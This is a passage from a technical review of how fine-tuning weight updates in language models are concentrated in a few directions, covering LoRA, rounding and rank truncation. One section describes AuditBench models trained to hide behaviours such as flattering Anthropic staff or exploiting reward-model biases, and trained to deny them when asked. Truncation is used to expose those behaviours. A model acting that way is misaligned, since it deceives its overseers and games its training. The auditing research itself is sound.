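| OLMo 2 1B, DPO to RL | 0.3% | 51.6% | 92% | 1.3% | 33.6% | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 89% | 0.2% | 98% | 19.4% | 43.4% | 44 |
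| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 92% | 0.1% | 99% | 19.1% | 43.2% | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 156% | 0.1% | 99% | 20.0% | 43.2% | 61 |

All thirteen updates have the same general shape. In each, the threshold count is above 90% of the maximum, and the stable rank is 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. The strong directions can still be numerous. In Qwen3-8B, an average of 243 directions per matrix stand out from noise, across 252 matrices, so understanding the fine-tune by examining each strong direction would mean examining about 60,000.

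Concentration varies a lot between releases. The weight change in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B has a stable rank of 28% of the maximum, compared with 9.7% for Altaf's own SFT of the same base, and Altaf does not know why they differ. The changes in the code and mathematics specialists, which are about as large as the weights themselves, are more concentrated than the instruction-tuned release's in one case and less in two. Published models differ in data, amount of training and recipe all at once, so these comparisons can't show what causes the differences.

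### What the training data changes

For the stricter comparison with other fine-tunes of the same base, Altaf trained each model separately on 10,000 instruction examples, on Wikipedia articles, on Python files, and on the same Wikipedia articles with the words in each document shuffled.

The training data affects the shape of the spectrum, but instruction data does not stand out. On Qwen, the instruction, Wikipedia and code updates have stable ranks of 9.7%, 9.3% and 9.4%, and Altaf's confidence intervals for the differences include zero. On SmolLM2, the code update is the least concentrated and the Wikipedia update the most, with the instruction update in between. Repeating the SmolLM2 runs with new random seeds and new samples of the data moved each result by no more than 0.03 percentage points, much less than the gaps between datasets.

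The runs used equal numbers of tokens, but because Python files are long, the code runs took about 700 optimiser steps while SFT took about 1,850. When Altaf trained on code for as many steps as SFT, the code update became even less concentrated, which widened its difference from SFT. Matching the token counts is also an imperfect control because the SFT runs learned only from the answers in each example, while the others learned from every token.

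The data has a clearer effect on *which* directions an update uses. Altaf took the 16 strongest output directions of each matrix's update and measured how much they overlap between runs, on a scale where 1 means the same 16-dimensional space. On SmolLM2, two runs on the same kind of data overlap by 0.34 to 0.51. Runs on different kinds of data (instructions, Wikipedia and code) overlap by 0.12 to 0.13, and random directions overlap by about 0.02.

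For preference training, Altaf ran DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers, then repeated it after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, which left no consistent preference to learn. On new pairs, the first model favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, which is chance. The two updates are nearly identical in size and in every measure of rank. Their strongest directions overlap by 0.27, while those of two DPO runs with correct labels overlap by 0.28. However, the two runs shared half of their labels, the first run learned its preferences only moderately well, and Altaf tested only one model. Stronger preference training might still look different.

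The shuffled text gave the most concentrated updates, with a stable rank 39 times below that of noise on SmolLM2 and 21% of the energy in a single direction. A model can learn little from shuffled text beyond word frequencies, so Altaf checked whether the strongest directions push the model's output towards common tokens. In late layers they often do, but so do the strongest directions of the SFT and code updates, and the concentration remains unexplained. Still, because the least meaningful training data gave the most concentrated updates, a low-rank change is not by itself evidence that a model has learned something meaningful.

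### Where the strong directions come from

Part of the concentration probably comes from how gradients are built. Take one weight matrix W, and let xₜ be its input at token t. Let gₜ be the list of numbers that describes how the training loss would respond to a small change in the matrix's output at that token. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is then

G = g₁x₁ᵀ + g₂x₂ᵀ + … + g_T x_Tᵀ

with one term per token. Each term has rank one, so a gradient from a single token has rank one and a gradient from T tokens has rank at most T. That limit rarely matters in practice. Altaf's batches held up to about 8,000 tokens, and no matrix in Qwen2.5-0.5B has a rank above 896.

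Strong directions appear when the inputs have something in common. Suppose every input is the same vector μ plus a part that varies from token to token, written x̃ₜ. The gradient splits into two pieces:

G = (g₁ + … + g_T)μᵀ + (g₁x̃₁ᵀ + … + g_T x̃_Tᵀ)

The first piece has rank one regardless of the number of tokens. If μ accounts for half of the squared length of a typical input, this piece has about half of the gradient's energy even when the gs point in random directions, and more when their directions are similar. The second piece spreads the rest over as many directions as the varying parts span. Full fine-tuning adds up thousands of these gradients, so input directions that recur from batch to batch can build up into strong components of ΔW, while the parts that differ form a tail of weaker components.

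Altaf cites earlier findings that gradient descent moves mostly within a small subspace and that the gradients of these layers are approximately low-rank, but does not test whether these properties explain the concentration.

The optimiser then changes the picture. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. Its first step is therefore close to the *sign* of the gradient, +1 or −1 in each entry times the learning rate. Taking signs can raise the rank a great deal. For example, this matrix has rank two, because each row is the row above plus (1, 1, 1):

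| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Its signs are +1 on and below the diagonal and −1 above it, and the matrix of those signs has rank three. The same pattern has full rank at any size, so the scaling can turn a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank two into one of rank 1,000. The new matrix is still concentrated, with about 81% of its energy in its two strongest directions and the rest in a long tail. The scaling can therefore produce a spectrum like the ones Altaf measured, but this example doesn't show that it does so in real training. Comparing updates from several optimisers on the same data would help settle whether it does, and Altaf lists other optimisers among the baselines still to try.

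### Why LoRA updates are not evidence

The rank of a LoRA update cannot exceed the chosen r, but LoRA also concentrates updates when that cap is too high to matter.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model's matrices have a maximum rank of 768. Full fine-tuning gave updates with an entropy effective rank above 400. LoRA with r = 768 could have represented any of those updates, but with one common setting of α, a constant that scales the adapter's contribution, its updates had an effective rank under 100.

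One reason is that a LoRA update is a product, BA, and multiplying two matrices tends to exaggerate the differences among their singular values. If B and A each have singular values of 10 and 1 along matching directions, the product has 100 and 1. The first training step also differs. Full fine-tuning with learning rate η and no rescaling changes W by −ηG. LoRA starts with B at zero and A at random values A₀, and Shuttleworth and colleagues show that its first step is

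ΔW = −η(α/r)² G A₀ᵀA₀

When r is small, the factor A₀ᵀA₀ keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along r randomly chosen input directions. The spectrum of an adapter therefore depends partly on LoRA itself.

It is less clear whether tasks need the high rank that full fine-tuning produces. Biderman and colleagues found that after continued pre-training on code, LoRA at rank 256 scored 22.4% on a Python programming test, compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning. They suggested that the high rank of the full update might explain the gap. But after training on a smaller set of programming questions and answers, the two methods scored about the same, with 49.8% for LoRA at rank 256 and 49.7% for full fine-tuning.

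### New directions in the weights themselves

Shuttleworth and colleagues' main result concerns W rather than ΔW. They took the SVD of each weight matrix before and after training and examined the ten strongest directions afterwards. They called a direction an "intruder dimension" if it had a low cosine similarity with *every* direction of the pre-trained matrix. LoRA models had many, at ranks up to 16 in RoBERTa-base and up to at least 256 in Llama-2-7B. Fully fine-tuned models had almost none, and a LoRA model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048 had none. When they searched beyond the top ten, models trained on code were an exception, with similar numbers of intruders under both methods.

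This result is not evidence about the rank of ΔW, because a small enough ΔW of any rank leaves the strongest directions of W almost unchanged. In *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that, across language and vision models, the leading directions moved less when the largest singular value of ΔW was smaller relative to that of W. In some matrices the two values were about equal, but the leading directions still stayed in place because the update pointed along them.

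*Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the reverse. After full fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B on commonsense questions, the strongest directions of W were nearly perpendicular to the pre-trained ones, and the weaker directions had hardly moved. Si and colleagues compared each direction with the pre-trained one in the same position, so two directions that traded places would look like a large change. Such swaps can't be the whole explanation, because Yu and colleagues also compared by position and found that the directions were stable. The model, the data or the size of the update could also be responsible. Shuttleworth and colleagues' finding has better support, since they searched all the pre-trained directions for a match and covered chat, code, mathematics and six classification tasks. Si and colleagues show only a random selection of layers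 from one model.

### Rounding can erase an update or add to its rank

The numbers that bf16 can represent near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If a training program stores a weight of 0.02 in bf16 and a step changes it by less than half that spacing, about 0.00006, the weight rounds back to its old value, so thousands of small steps in the same direction can have no effect. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and Altaf's learning rate was 0.00002, which is below that threshold.

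Altaf ran into this problem in a first round of training with bf16 weights, where between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed and the measured "update" was an artefact of rounding. For the published results, Altaf kept the weights in 32-bit precision, used bf16 only for computation, and confirmed afterwards that at most about one weight in 100,000 was unchanged.

Rounding also adds error to ΔW when developers train in high precision and publish the model in bf16. Each published checkpoint has its own rounding errors, and subtracting two checkpoints leaves a mixture of them in ΔW. If the errors are independent, this mixture is about 0.2% of the size of the weights. That hardly matters for an update of 8%, but the DPO and RL stages of OLMo 2 changed the weights by only 0.4% and 0.3%. Since rounding errors have little structure, they add many weak directions. The threshold count includes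 those directions, but they have little effect on the stable rank.

To find out which pairs this affects, Altaf simulated the rounding and counted how many singular values of each ΔW exceeded the largest one from the simulated error. In most pairs, between 91% and 100% did. The share was 78% for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, 13% for the OLMo 2 DPO stage and 3% for the RL stage. The simulation probably overstates the problem, because the two rounding errors are not independent when a weight barely moves. But in these three pairs, many weights have the same stored value before and after training, which is direct evidence of rounding. The DPO and RL updates therefore look like a small number of real directions on top of rounding noise, so Altaf draws no conclusion about preference training or RL from their very low stable ranks.

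The same doubt applies to Mukherjee and colleagues' results. All their checkpoints were in bf16, and most of the weights had not changed. They attribute this sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model already writes. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers also left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on less familiar text left only about 7% unchanged. But familiar text should also produce smaller updates, which bf16 erases more often. Rounding may also have inflated their ranks, which were over 99% of the maximum, but nobody has shown this for those models.

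### Checking that one model descends from the other

The cosine check that revealed the wrong base for OLMo 2 treats all the weights of each model as one long vector. Altaf found a cosine of 0.99 or more for all seven base and instruct pairs, and for the OLMo 2 stages once they were compared with the right parent. The code and mathematics specialists had values of 0.20 to 0.60 because they had so much additional training, so a value in that range does not by itself mean that the models are unrelated.

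Closely related checkpoints are harder to tell apart. The developers of OLMo 2 published the final checkpoints of three late pre-training runs, and the SFT model had a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the third and 0.991 with the other two. Altaf chose the third partly because the model's documentation describes the first two runs as exploratory, but has not confirmed the choice with the developers.

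## How much behaviour the strongest weight directions carry

The singular values of ΔW measure how far training moved the weights along each direction, not how much each direction affects the model's output. A direction with 4% of the energy could produce the whole change in behaviour, or none of it if ordinary text never activates its input direction. Some researchers therefore define rank as the smallest number of singular directions per matrix that reproduce the fine-tuned model's behaviour when added to the base model.

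### Rank truncation step by step

The usual test is rank truncation:

1. Take the SVD of the weight difference for every matrix in the model.
2. Keep only the k strongest pieces of each, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ.
3. Add these pieces to the base weights, in all the matrices at once.
4. Give the base, truncated and fine-tuned models the same test.
5. Raise k until the truncated model keeps enough of the gain, for instance 95%.

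The share of the gain that the truncated model keeps is

(truncated score − base score) / (fine-tuned score − base score)

Leaving out the base score makes truncation look better than it is. Suppose the base model scores 60%, the fine-tuned model 80% and the truncated model 70%. Truncation has lost half of the gain from fine-tuning, but the truncated model still has 87.5% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

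Keeping k = 1 means one direction in every matrix, which in Qwen3-8B still adds up to 252 directions.

The reverse test, which removes the k strongest directions and keeps the rest, is also useful. The shares of behaviour that the two parts carry need not add up to 100%, because layers interact and either part of the update may be enough on its own. Numerical precision also matters, since Altaf found that running an edited model in bf16 distorted an edit of the weakest directions by 16% to 25% of the edit's size.

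### One direction per matrix after reinforcement learning

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim. It studies models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning (RL) to solve mathematics problems, and reports that the single strongest direction of each ΔW recovers over 99% of the gain in reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers, did not show this. The result is compatible with the finding that RL updates have nearly full rank, because one direction of a full-rank matrix can still produce most of its effect on behaviour.

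The result also held outside mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter model trained by playing a simple form of poker against itself won 65% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and the one-direction version won 62%.

The paper's "Rank-1" models keep one direction per matrix, while its "Rank-1%" models keep the strongest 1%, or about 41 directions in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The paper's opening comparison across five benchmarks uses the "Rank-1%" models.

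The 99% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because it includes what the base model could already do. Cai and colleagues measure "relative accuracy", the truncated model's accuracy divided by the fully trained model's. In one of their runs, the model scored 70% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, after a tenth of its training and 81% at the end, so the early checkpoint already had a relative accuracy of 87%.

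### The kept direction is made stronger

After isolating the strongest direction, Cai and colleagues also multiply it until it is as large as the whole update. They measure size by the "L2 norm", which could mean either the largest singular value or the Frobenius norm, the square root of the total energy. They must mean the Frobenius norm, because they report that the strongest direction makes up only 19.3% of the norm of an RL update. The strongest direction has the same largest singular value as the full update, so under the other reading its share would be 100% and the multiplication would change nothing. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper with one author in common, confirms that the Frobenius norm is meant.

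The multiplier is then

√(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / σ₁ = √(stable rank)

The top direction has 19.3% of the update's norm, or 3.7% of its energy, which gives a stable rank of about 27. The procedure therefore makes this direction about five times stronger than training made it. It amplifies the top direction more when the update is less concentrated.

The table shows MATH-500 results for five kinds of training. The multipliers are approximate because they are calculated from the reported shares, which are averages over many matrices.

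| Training | Average norm of ΔW | Top direction's share of the norm | Multiplier | Relative accuracy, one direction | Relative accuracy, top 1% | Relative accuracy, top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from another model's answers | 21.24 | 12.6% | 7.9 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 23.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 7.7% | 13.0 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 46.8% |
| Distillation on the model's own answers | 1.46 | 10.5% | 9.6 | 56.4% | 64.5% | 89.3% |
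| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 8.8 | 62.3% | 71.5% | 93.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.01 | 19.3% | 5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A relative accuracy of 2.5% means that the truncated SFT model fails almost every problem, including the many that its base model could solve. If truncation had only removed what SFT taught, the model would have performed about as well as its base, so the edit also damaged the model. A likely reason is that the SFT updates are about a thousand times larger than the RL updates, and the procedure puts that entire size into one direction. Relative accuracy also rises consistently as the updates get smaller. The comparison therefore can't show that SFT needs more directions than RL, because the updates differ in size as well as in the kind of training. The SFT run also used a learning rate ten times that of the RL runs, and the first distilled model had a different base.

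Amplification cannot explain the results in the last column, because keeping 90% of the directions leaves almost nothing to amplify. The weakest 10% of directions hold at most 10% of the energy, and only about 0.1% in a square random matrix. Yet removing them cut the SFT model's accuracy by more than half. Altaf removed the weakest 17% of directions from the post-training update of Qwen3-0.6B and found no measurable effect on arithmetic word problems. The two results come from different models and tests, but they differ enough that the SFT figures need an independent check.

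For RL, the strongest direction in each matrix is enough only when it is amplified to compensate for the directions that truncation removed. Cai and colleagues varied its strength and found that accuracy rose quickly at first, then levelled off, with the best result at about 0.7 times the norm of the full update. The direction's original strength is about 0.19 times that norm, and Ye and colleagues write that it would be too small to take effect without rescaling. These RL updates are therefore not functionally rank one by the strict definition.

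### Why one direction can be enough

When Cai and colleagues added other directions one at a time, these also improved reasoning, but less than the first did, and the improvement shrank with the singular value. Several perpendicular directions therefore seem to push the model towards the same behaviour, which would explain why strengthening one can make up for losing the others.

The behaviour may also be easy to trigger. Cai and colleagues took the first 20 tokens of the one-direction model's solutions, about one sentence each, and had the base model continue from there. With its weights unchanged, the base model came close to the fully trained model's performance. The words where the base and RL-trained models differed were often openings such as "Alright" or turning points such as "Wait". If much of the gain comes from starting a solution in a different style, a single direction could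 plausibly produce that gain. We would still not know how many directions a model needs to learn a new ability.

The same paper claims that the strongest direction changes linearly during training, so that early checkpoints predict the final update. Its evidence is that regressing accuracy on the direction's coordinates across checkpoints gives an average R² of 0.914 (1 is a perfect fit). But each direction has thousands of coordinates, and this kind of regression fits almost anything when coordinates greatly outnumber checkpoints. With 200 checkpoints and 4,096 coordinates, vectors of pure noise would give an R² of about 0.95.

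Extrapolation is a better test, and its results are mixed. Cai and colleagues predicted the final update for three RL algorithms from 40% of the way through training, then tested the resulting models on six benchmarks. For one algorithm, the predicted model gained almost everything that the remaining training would have added. For another, it gained just under half. Its relative accuracy was still 95%, because the starting checkpoint was already at 91%.

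### What the single direction leaves out

Ye and colleagues tested whether the other directions are needed during training. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on an arithmetic puzzle. Every ten steps they replaced the accumulated update with its strongest direction, then let training continue without restriction. The models earned clearly lower rewards on the training problems than models trained normally, but their accuracy on new problems was only slightly lower. Ye and colleagues conclude that the other directions mostly fit the training set, an effect they call "implicit reward overfitting".

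They also applied a single truncation to finished models and measured abilities other than mathematics. In four models trained with RL alone, 15 of 16 scores on instruction following, general knowledge and safety fell, by 2.6 to 7.2 points. They attribute this to the removal of the weaker directions, which they say preserve these abilities.

The scores of Qwen2.5-7B-R1 suggest a different explanation. The table compares this model, before and after truncation, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which appears to be the model it was trained from.

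| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | After RL | RL update cut to one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IF-Eval) | 78.7 | 78.2 | 74.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.6 | 74.3 | 71.2 |
| Harder knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 45.0 | 52.9 | 49.6 |
| Safety (SafetyBench) | 78.3 | 77.4 | 73.2 |

On three of the four tests, the truncated model does worse than the starting model, which had no RL, so the amplified top direction must be doing some damage. The weaker directions might offset that damage in the full update, or the top direction might do little damage unless it is several times stronger. Testing it at its original strength would help separate these explanations. On MMLU-Pro, where RL helped, the truncated model keeps 58% of the gain.

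Ye and colleagues then trained a rank-one LoRA adapter with RL and compared it with the strongest direction of a full update. The two matrices had a cosine similarity near zero, although their output directions were more closely aligned than their input directions. So even when a rank-one solution exists, truncating a full update to rank one may not recover it.

### Robot-control models keep most of the gain in four directions

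*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner case in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The part of the model that plans the movement starts from random noise and removes it over a few steps. Small components called timestep modules receive only the current step as input and adjust the rest of the network for that step.

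In the model π0.5, RL concentrated 95% of the energy of its change to these modules in 6 to 30 directions, compared with 250 to 650 for imitation learning. The updates to the attention and MLP matrices, however, stayed high-rank.

The gradient formula explains much of this, because each distinct input adds at most one to the gradient's rank. If the model removes noise in five steps, a timestep module receives only five distinct inputs, so its gradient has rank at most five, however many movements the model is trained on. The usual imitation training samples steps from a continuous range, so the module receives many distinct inputs. When Oh and colleagues restricted imitation training to a few fixed steps, its updates became low-rank too. The low rank therefore comes mainly from the small number of distinct inputs, not from reinforcement learning.

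The truncation test resets the attention and MLP matrices to their values before RL and keeps only the four strongest directions of each timestep-module update, at their original strength. The table gives success rates in percent. The last column is the share of the modules' gain that the four directions keep.

| Test | Before RL | Full timestep-module updates | Top four directions only | Top four removed | Gain kept by the top four |
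|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 85.0 | 94.8 | 90.4 | 79.6 | 55% |
| LIBERO-Object | 95.4 | 99.0 | 96.6 | 51.8 | 33% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 82.8 | 91.4 | 89.4 | 78.4 | 77% |
| ManiSkill | 42.2 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 53.8 | 102% |
| MetaWorld | 42.8 | 69.6 | 66.6 | 22.6 | 89% |
| CALVIN | 61.8 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 48.7 | 99% |

On the three tests where RL helped most, the four strongest directions preserve at least 89% of the gain. The share is low only on tests with little room for improvement, where a difference of a few points changes it a lot. When these four directions are removed, the remaining weaker ones leave the model worse than before RL on five of the six tests.

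Other models in the same study fit the pattern less well. In GR00T N1.5, the timestep modules accounted for only about a fifth of the gain from RL on the LIBERO tests, so a truncation limited to those modules leaves out most of the effect of training. In GR00T N1.6, the top four directions kept 91% of the modules' gain, but the update with those four directions removed still kept 61%.

### Truncation can uncover hidden behaviour

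Safety researchers have also tried truncation on models trained to hide a behaviour. AuditBench is a set of 56 models, all LoRA adapters, with 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Its creators trained each behaviour into a model using either documents that describe it or chat transcripts that demonstrate it, then trained the model not to admit to it. In one model that the researchers examined closely, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2.

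The researchers cut every matrix to rank one and asked each truncated model 15 general questions about whether it had any unusual habits. An AI investigator read the answers and guessed ten times at each model's hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right for 85% to 98% of the document-trained models, but for only 18% to 38% of the transcript-trained models.

Truncation is useful in this test because the truncated model describes the habit that the full fine-tuned model denies. The researchers suggest that the strongest direction holds the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones hold the training to deny it, but they call this speculative and have not verified it. Alternatively, the denial training may fail under any weakening of the adapter. Shrinking all the directions equally would test that.

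Rank may explain little of the gap between the two groups. Before the denial training, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the transcript-trained models 10.5%. The questions relied mostly on confession, and a model that has only seen examples of a habit may be unable to describe it. The document-trained adapters also had lower stable ranks, so the results do not show whether the gap comes from rank or from this difference in confession.

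Rank one failed on a model trained to exploit 52 known biases of a reward model, an automated scorer used in training. With one direction per matrix, the investigator identified none of the biases. With two directions, it identified three. With three directions, it again identified three and also worked out that reward models were involved. This was a brief experiment on a single model, again a LoRA adapter. LoRA makes updates more concentrated, so success on AuditBench may not carry over to fully fine-tuned models.

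### Do the directions match the training topic?

Researchers can also interpret the directions without running the edited model. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues did this for CLIP in *From Weights to Concepts* (2026). CLIP places images and text in the same vector space, so they could express a direction in the image part of the network as a combination of a few written concepts. They fine-tuned CLIP to recognise flowers, pets or birds, took the SVD of the changes in its attention heads, and asked a language model whether the resulting concepts fitted the training topic.

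Most singular directions of the weight changes matched the fine-tuning topic, after both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The top directions corresponded to concepts such as "alpine flowers" in the flower model and "english bulldog" in the pet model. Because most directions match, information about the topic is not confined to the first few. A direction can also match the topic without affecting the model's accuracy, and Gentile and colleagues did not test the effect on accuracy for these changes.

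### The same spectrum with the wrong directions

Other work tries to judge the depth of fine-tuning from rank alone. Altaf examines a claim by Wu and colleagues (2025) that post-training is superficial. Their evidence was that the entropy effective rank of the full weight matrices W was about 85% of the maximum both before and after post-training.

Altaf reproduced the measurement in Qwen3-0.6B, where post-training changed the effective rank of the weights by 0.13%. Replacing the real update with random numbers, scaled to match its size in each matrix, changed the effective rank by only 0.5%. A small change to a weight matrix cannot move its large singular values far, so nearly any update of this size would leave the effective rank almost the same.

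However, the random update cut the base model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%. In a second version, Altaf gave the random update exactly the real update's singular values and randomised only the directions. Accuracy fell to 5.8%, while the real update produced an instruction-tuned model that scores 64.5%. Every measure of rank is identical for these two updates, so rank can't be used to tell which one works. The experiment covers one model and one task, and as Altaf notes, it shows only that this measurement can't determine whether post-training is deep.

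A different test of behaviour would have reversed the ranking of the real and random updates. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. On Wikipedia articles, the random updates raised it from 18.1 to 33.1 and the real one to 50.1, because training a model to be an assistant makes it worse at continuing encyclopedia articles. Functional rank also depends on the chosen test.

### Shrinking the whole update

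Wu and colleagues also proposed an edit, Timber, that keeps the strong directions of ΔW and shrinks the weak ones, usually to a fifth of their strength. The cutoff between strong and weak is the entropy effective rank of ΔW. That measure is close to its value for noise, so the cutoff falls at a very high rank. In Qwen3-0.6B, Timber leaves 83% of the directions unchanged, and these carry 98.9% of the energy.

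Altaf compared Timber with two alternatives. One is a version of Timber that uses the much lower stable rank as the boundary. The other shrinks the whole update to the size that version gives it. The second benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 graduate-level science questions. All figures are percentages.

| Edit to the Qwen3-0.6B update | GSM8K, single answer | GSM8K, at least one of eight answers right | GPQA-Diamond, single answer |
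|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | 85.1 | 25.9 |
| Timber, weak directions × 0.2 | 62.3 | 85.3 | 26.9 |
| Stable-rank boundary, weak directions × 0.5 (× 0.2 on GPQA) | 62.9 | 86.9 | 21.3 |
| Whole update shrunk to the same size as the row above | 65.8 | 87.8 | 22.9 |

Timber had no detectable effect on either benchmark. Altaf's confidence interval excludes the five-point gain that Wu and colleagues reported for this model on GPQA-Diamond, though the two evaluations used different prompts and answer lengths. On GSM8K, shrinking all directions equally raised single-answer accuracy by 3.4 points, more than either method that picks out weak directions. On GPQA it lowered accuracy by about three points, with an interval that just includes zero. GPQA results are weak evidence about this model, because guessing among four options would score 25%.

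Altaf also tested rank truncation without amplification, removing the weak directions completely, on 300 GSM8K problems. Cutting at Timber's boundary made no measurable difference, while cutting at the stable rank removed 59% of the energy and lowered the score by 4.2 points. That drop is large relative to the gain from fine-tuning, which is only a few points because the base model already scores close to the instruction-tuned one on GSM8K.

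Work on compressing updates is another reason for caution about the strongest directions. Altaf cites Delta-CoMe, which found that plain low-rank truncation hurts performance and that storing the strong directions precisely and the weaker ones roughly works better. BitDelta keeps only the sign of each entry of ΔW and one scale per matrix, with little loss in performance. Taking signs usually raises the rank of a matrix, so BitDelta preserves behaviour while discarding the low-rank structure that truncation tries to keep. Updates seem redundant enough to still work after several kinds of lossy compression. A model that still works after truncation is therefore weak evidence that the strongest directions are special, unless other edits that remove as much of the update do clearly worse.

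## How a weight change becomes an activation change

A weight change ΔW can move activations in far fewer or far more directions than its rank. A full-rank ΔW may move them almost entirely along one line, and a rank-one ΔW may move them in hundreds of directions. The reasons are easiest to see in a single matrix, before later layers add to the change.

### One matrix with an unchanged input

Suppose the base and fine-tuned versions of a weight matrix receive the same input x. Their outputs differ by

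δ = ΔW x

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how much they vary along each direction. The covariance matrix of the differences is then

ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ

because δδᵀ = ΔW(xxᵀ)ΔWᵀ for each centred input, and averaging over inputs changes only the middle factor. Without centring, the formula still holds if Σ is the average of xxᵀ.

Each piece σuvᵀ of ΔW contributes σ² times the variance of the inputs along v to the energy of the activation differences. For example, suppose ΔW has two pieces, with singular values 10 and 1, and the inputs have a variance of 0.01 along the first v and 1 along the second, with no correlation between the two directions. The first piece has 99% of the energy of ΔW, but each piece contributes an energy of 1 to the activation differences. The stable rank is therefore 1.01 for ΔW and 2 for the activation differences.

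The spectra of ΔW and the activation differences match when the inputs vary equally in every direction. Otherwise, a steep spectrum in the activation differences can come from ΔW, from the inputs or from how the two align. For a single matrix, the exact rank of the activation differences cannot exceed the rank of ΔW or the number of directions in which the inputs vary.

The largest weight changes and the largest activation changes can also be in different channels (single coordinates). *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two descendants of the same base model. The 1% of channels with the largest activation differences overlapped by only 3.8% to 5.6% with the 1% whose weights differed most, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Effects from other layers and uneven inputs could account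 for some of the mismatch.

### A random update inherits the spectrum of its inputs

Now let ΔW have m rows of independent random entries with mean zero and variance s², so that it has no structure at all. The nonzero eigenvalues of ΔWΣΔWᵀ are the same as those of

Σ^½ (ΔWᵀΔW) Σ^½

where Σ^½ is the matrix whose square is Σ. Each diagonal entry of ΔWᵀΔW is a sum of m squares, about ms². Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of m random products that mostly cancel, leaving something of the order of √m·s². If m is large compared with the number of directions that the inputs use, ΔWᵀΔW is close to ms² times the identity matrix. The eigenvalues are then about ms² times those of Σ, and because every eigenvalue grows by the same factor, the shares stay the same. Inputs with 60% of their variance in one direction give differences with about 60% in one direction.

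The top share stays high even when m is not that large. For example, a random 1,000 × 1,000 ΔW has a stable rank of about 250. If the inputs have 60% of their variance in one direction and the rest spread equally over the others, the activation differences it produces have a stable rank of about 1.7.

Real activations can have a much steeper spectrum than this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured ten language models and found that the first principal component held 70% to 99.9% of the variance of the residual stream in the middle layers. This is caused by a few huge values, which appear in a few coordinates at a few token positions. In Llama-3.1-8B they are mostly at the first position, and leaving that position out lowers the first component's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7% when the first position is left out.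 If fine-tuning only lengthened every Qwen activation by 1%, the difference matrix would be 0.01 times the base activations, with nearly all its variance in one direction.

These figures overstate how steep the input spectrum is for most weight matrices, because a transformer usually rescales each activation to a standard length before multiplying it by a weight matrix. If one token in 500 has an activation 100 times longer than the others, it holds 95% of the energy before rescaling and 0.2% afterwards.

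### Rounding errors as a test case

Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, which changes every matrix without any training. *Preserve-Then-Quantize* (2026) describes the resulting error, once normalised, as behaving like unstructured noise. The error is therefore a reasonable substitute for a random ΔW, and researchers have studied its effect on activations.

In *ASER*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2024) rounded the weights of LLaMA3-8B. For four kinds of matrix in one late layer, they compared the singular values of the weight error with those of the output error, which is the weight error multiplied by real inputs. The output error's singular values fell more steeply, with a few large values and a long tail. Across the model, the output error had a lower effective rank in attention matrices than in MLP matrices, and in early layers than in late ones.

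This is good evidence for inheritance, since the rounding used no training data that could have given it a structure. It also suggests that rescaling does not remove the effect, because two of the four kinds of matrix take as input activations that the model has already rescaled. But Zhao and colleagues plot only the 128 largest singular values out of 4,096, each relative to the largest, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. *LQER* (2024) provides similar evidence. Multiplying the weight error by the typical size of each input channel, with no other information about the inputs, made the error's singular values fall faster.

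Quantisation researchers use the covariance formula too. *Scale Sensitivity in Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization* (2026) writes the error in one output channel as XXᵀ multiplied on both sides by the channel's weight error, where X holds the inputs. Up to a constant, this is one diagonal entry of ΔWΣΔWᵀ. When XXᵀ is the identity matrix, the expression reduces to the ordinary squared error in the weights.

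### Trained updates favour common inputs

Altaf's test with randomised directions showed that the directions of a trained ΔW are related to the rest of the model. One reason is that each token adds a term gxᵀ to the gradient, so the gradient's rows have their largest components in the directions where the inputs do.

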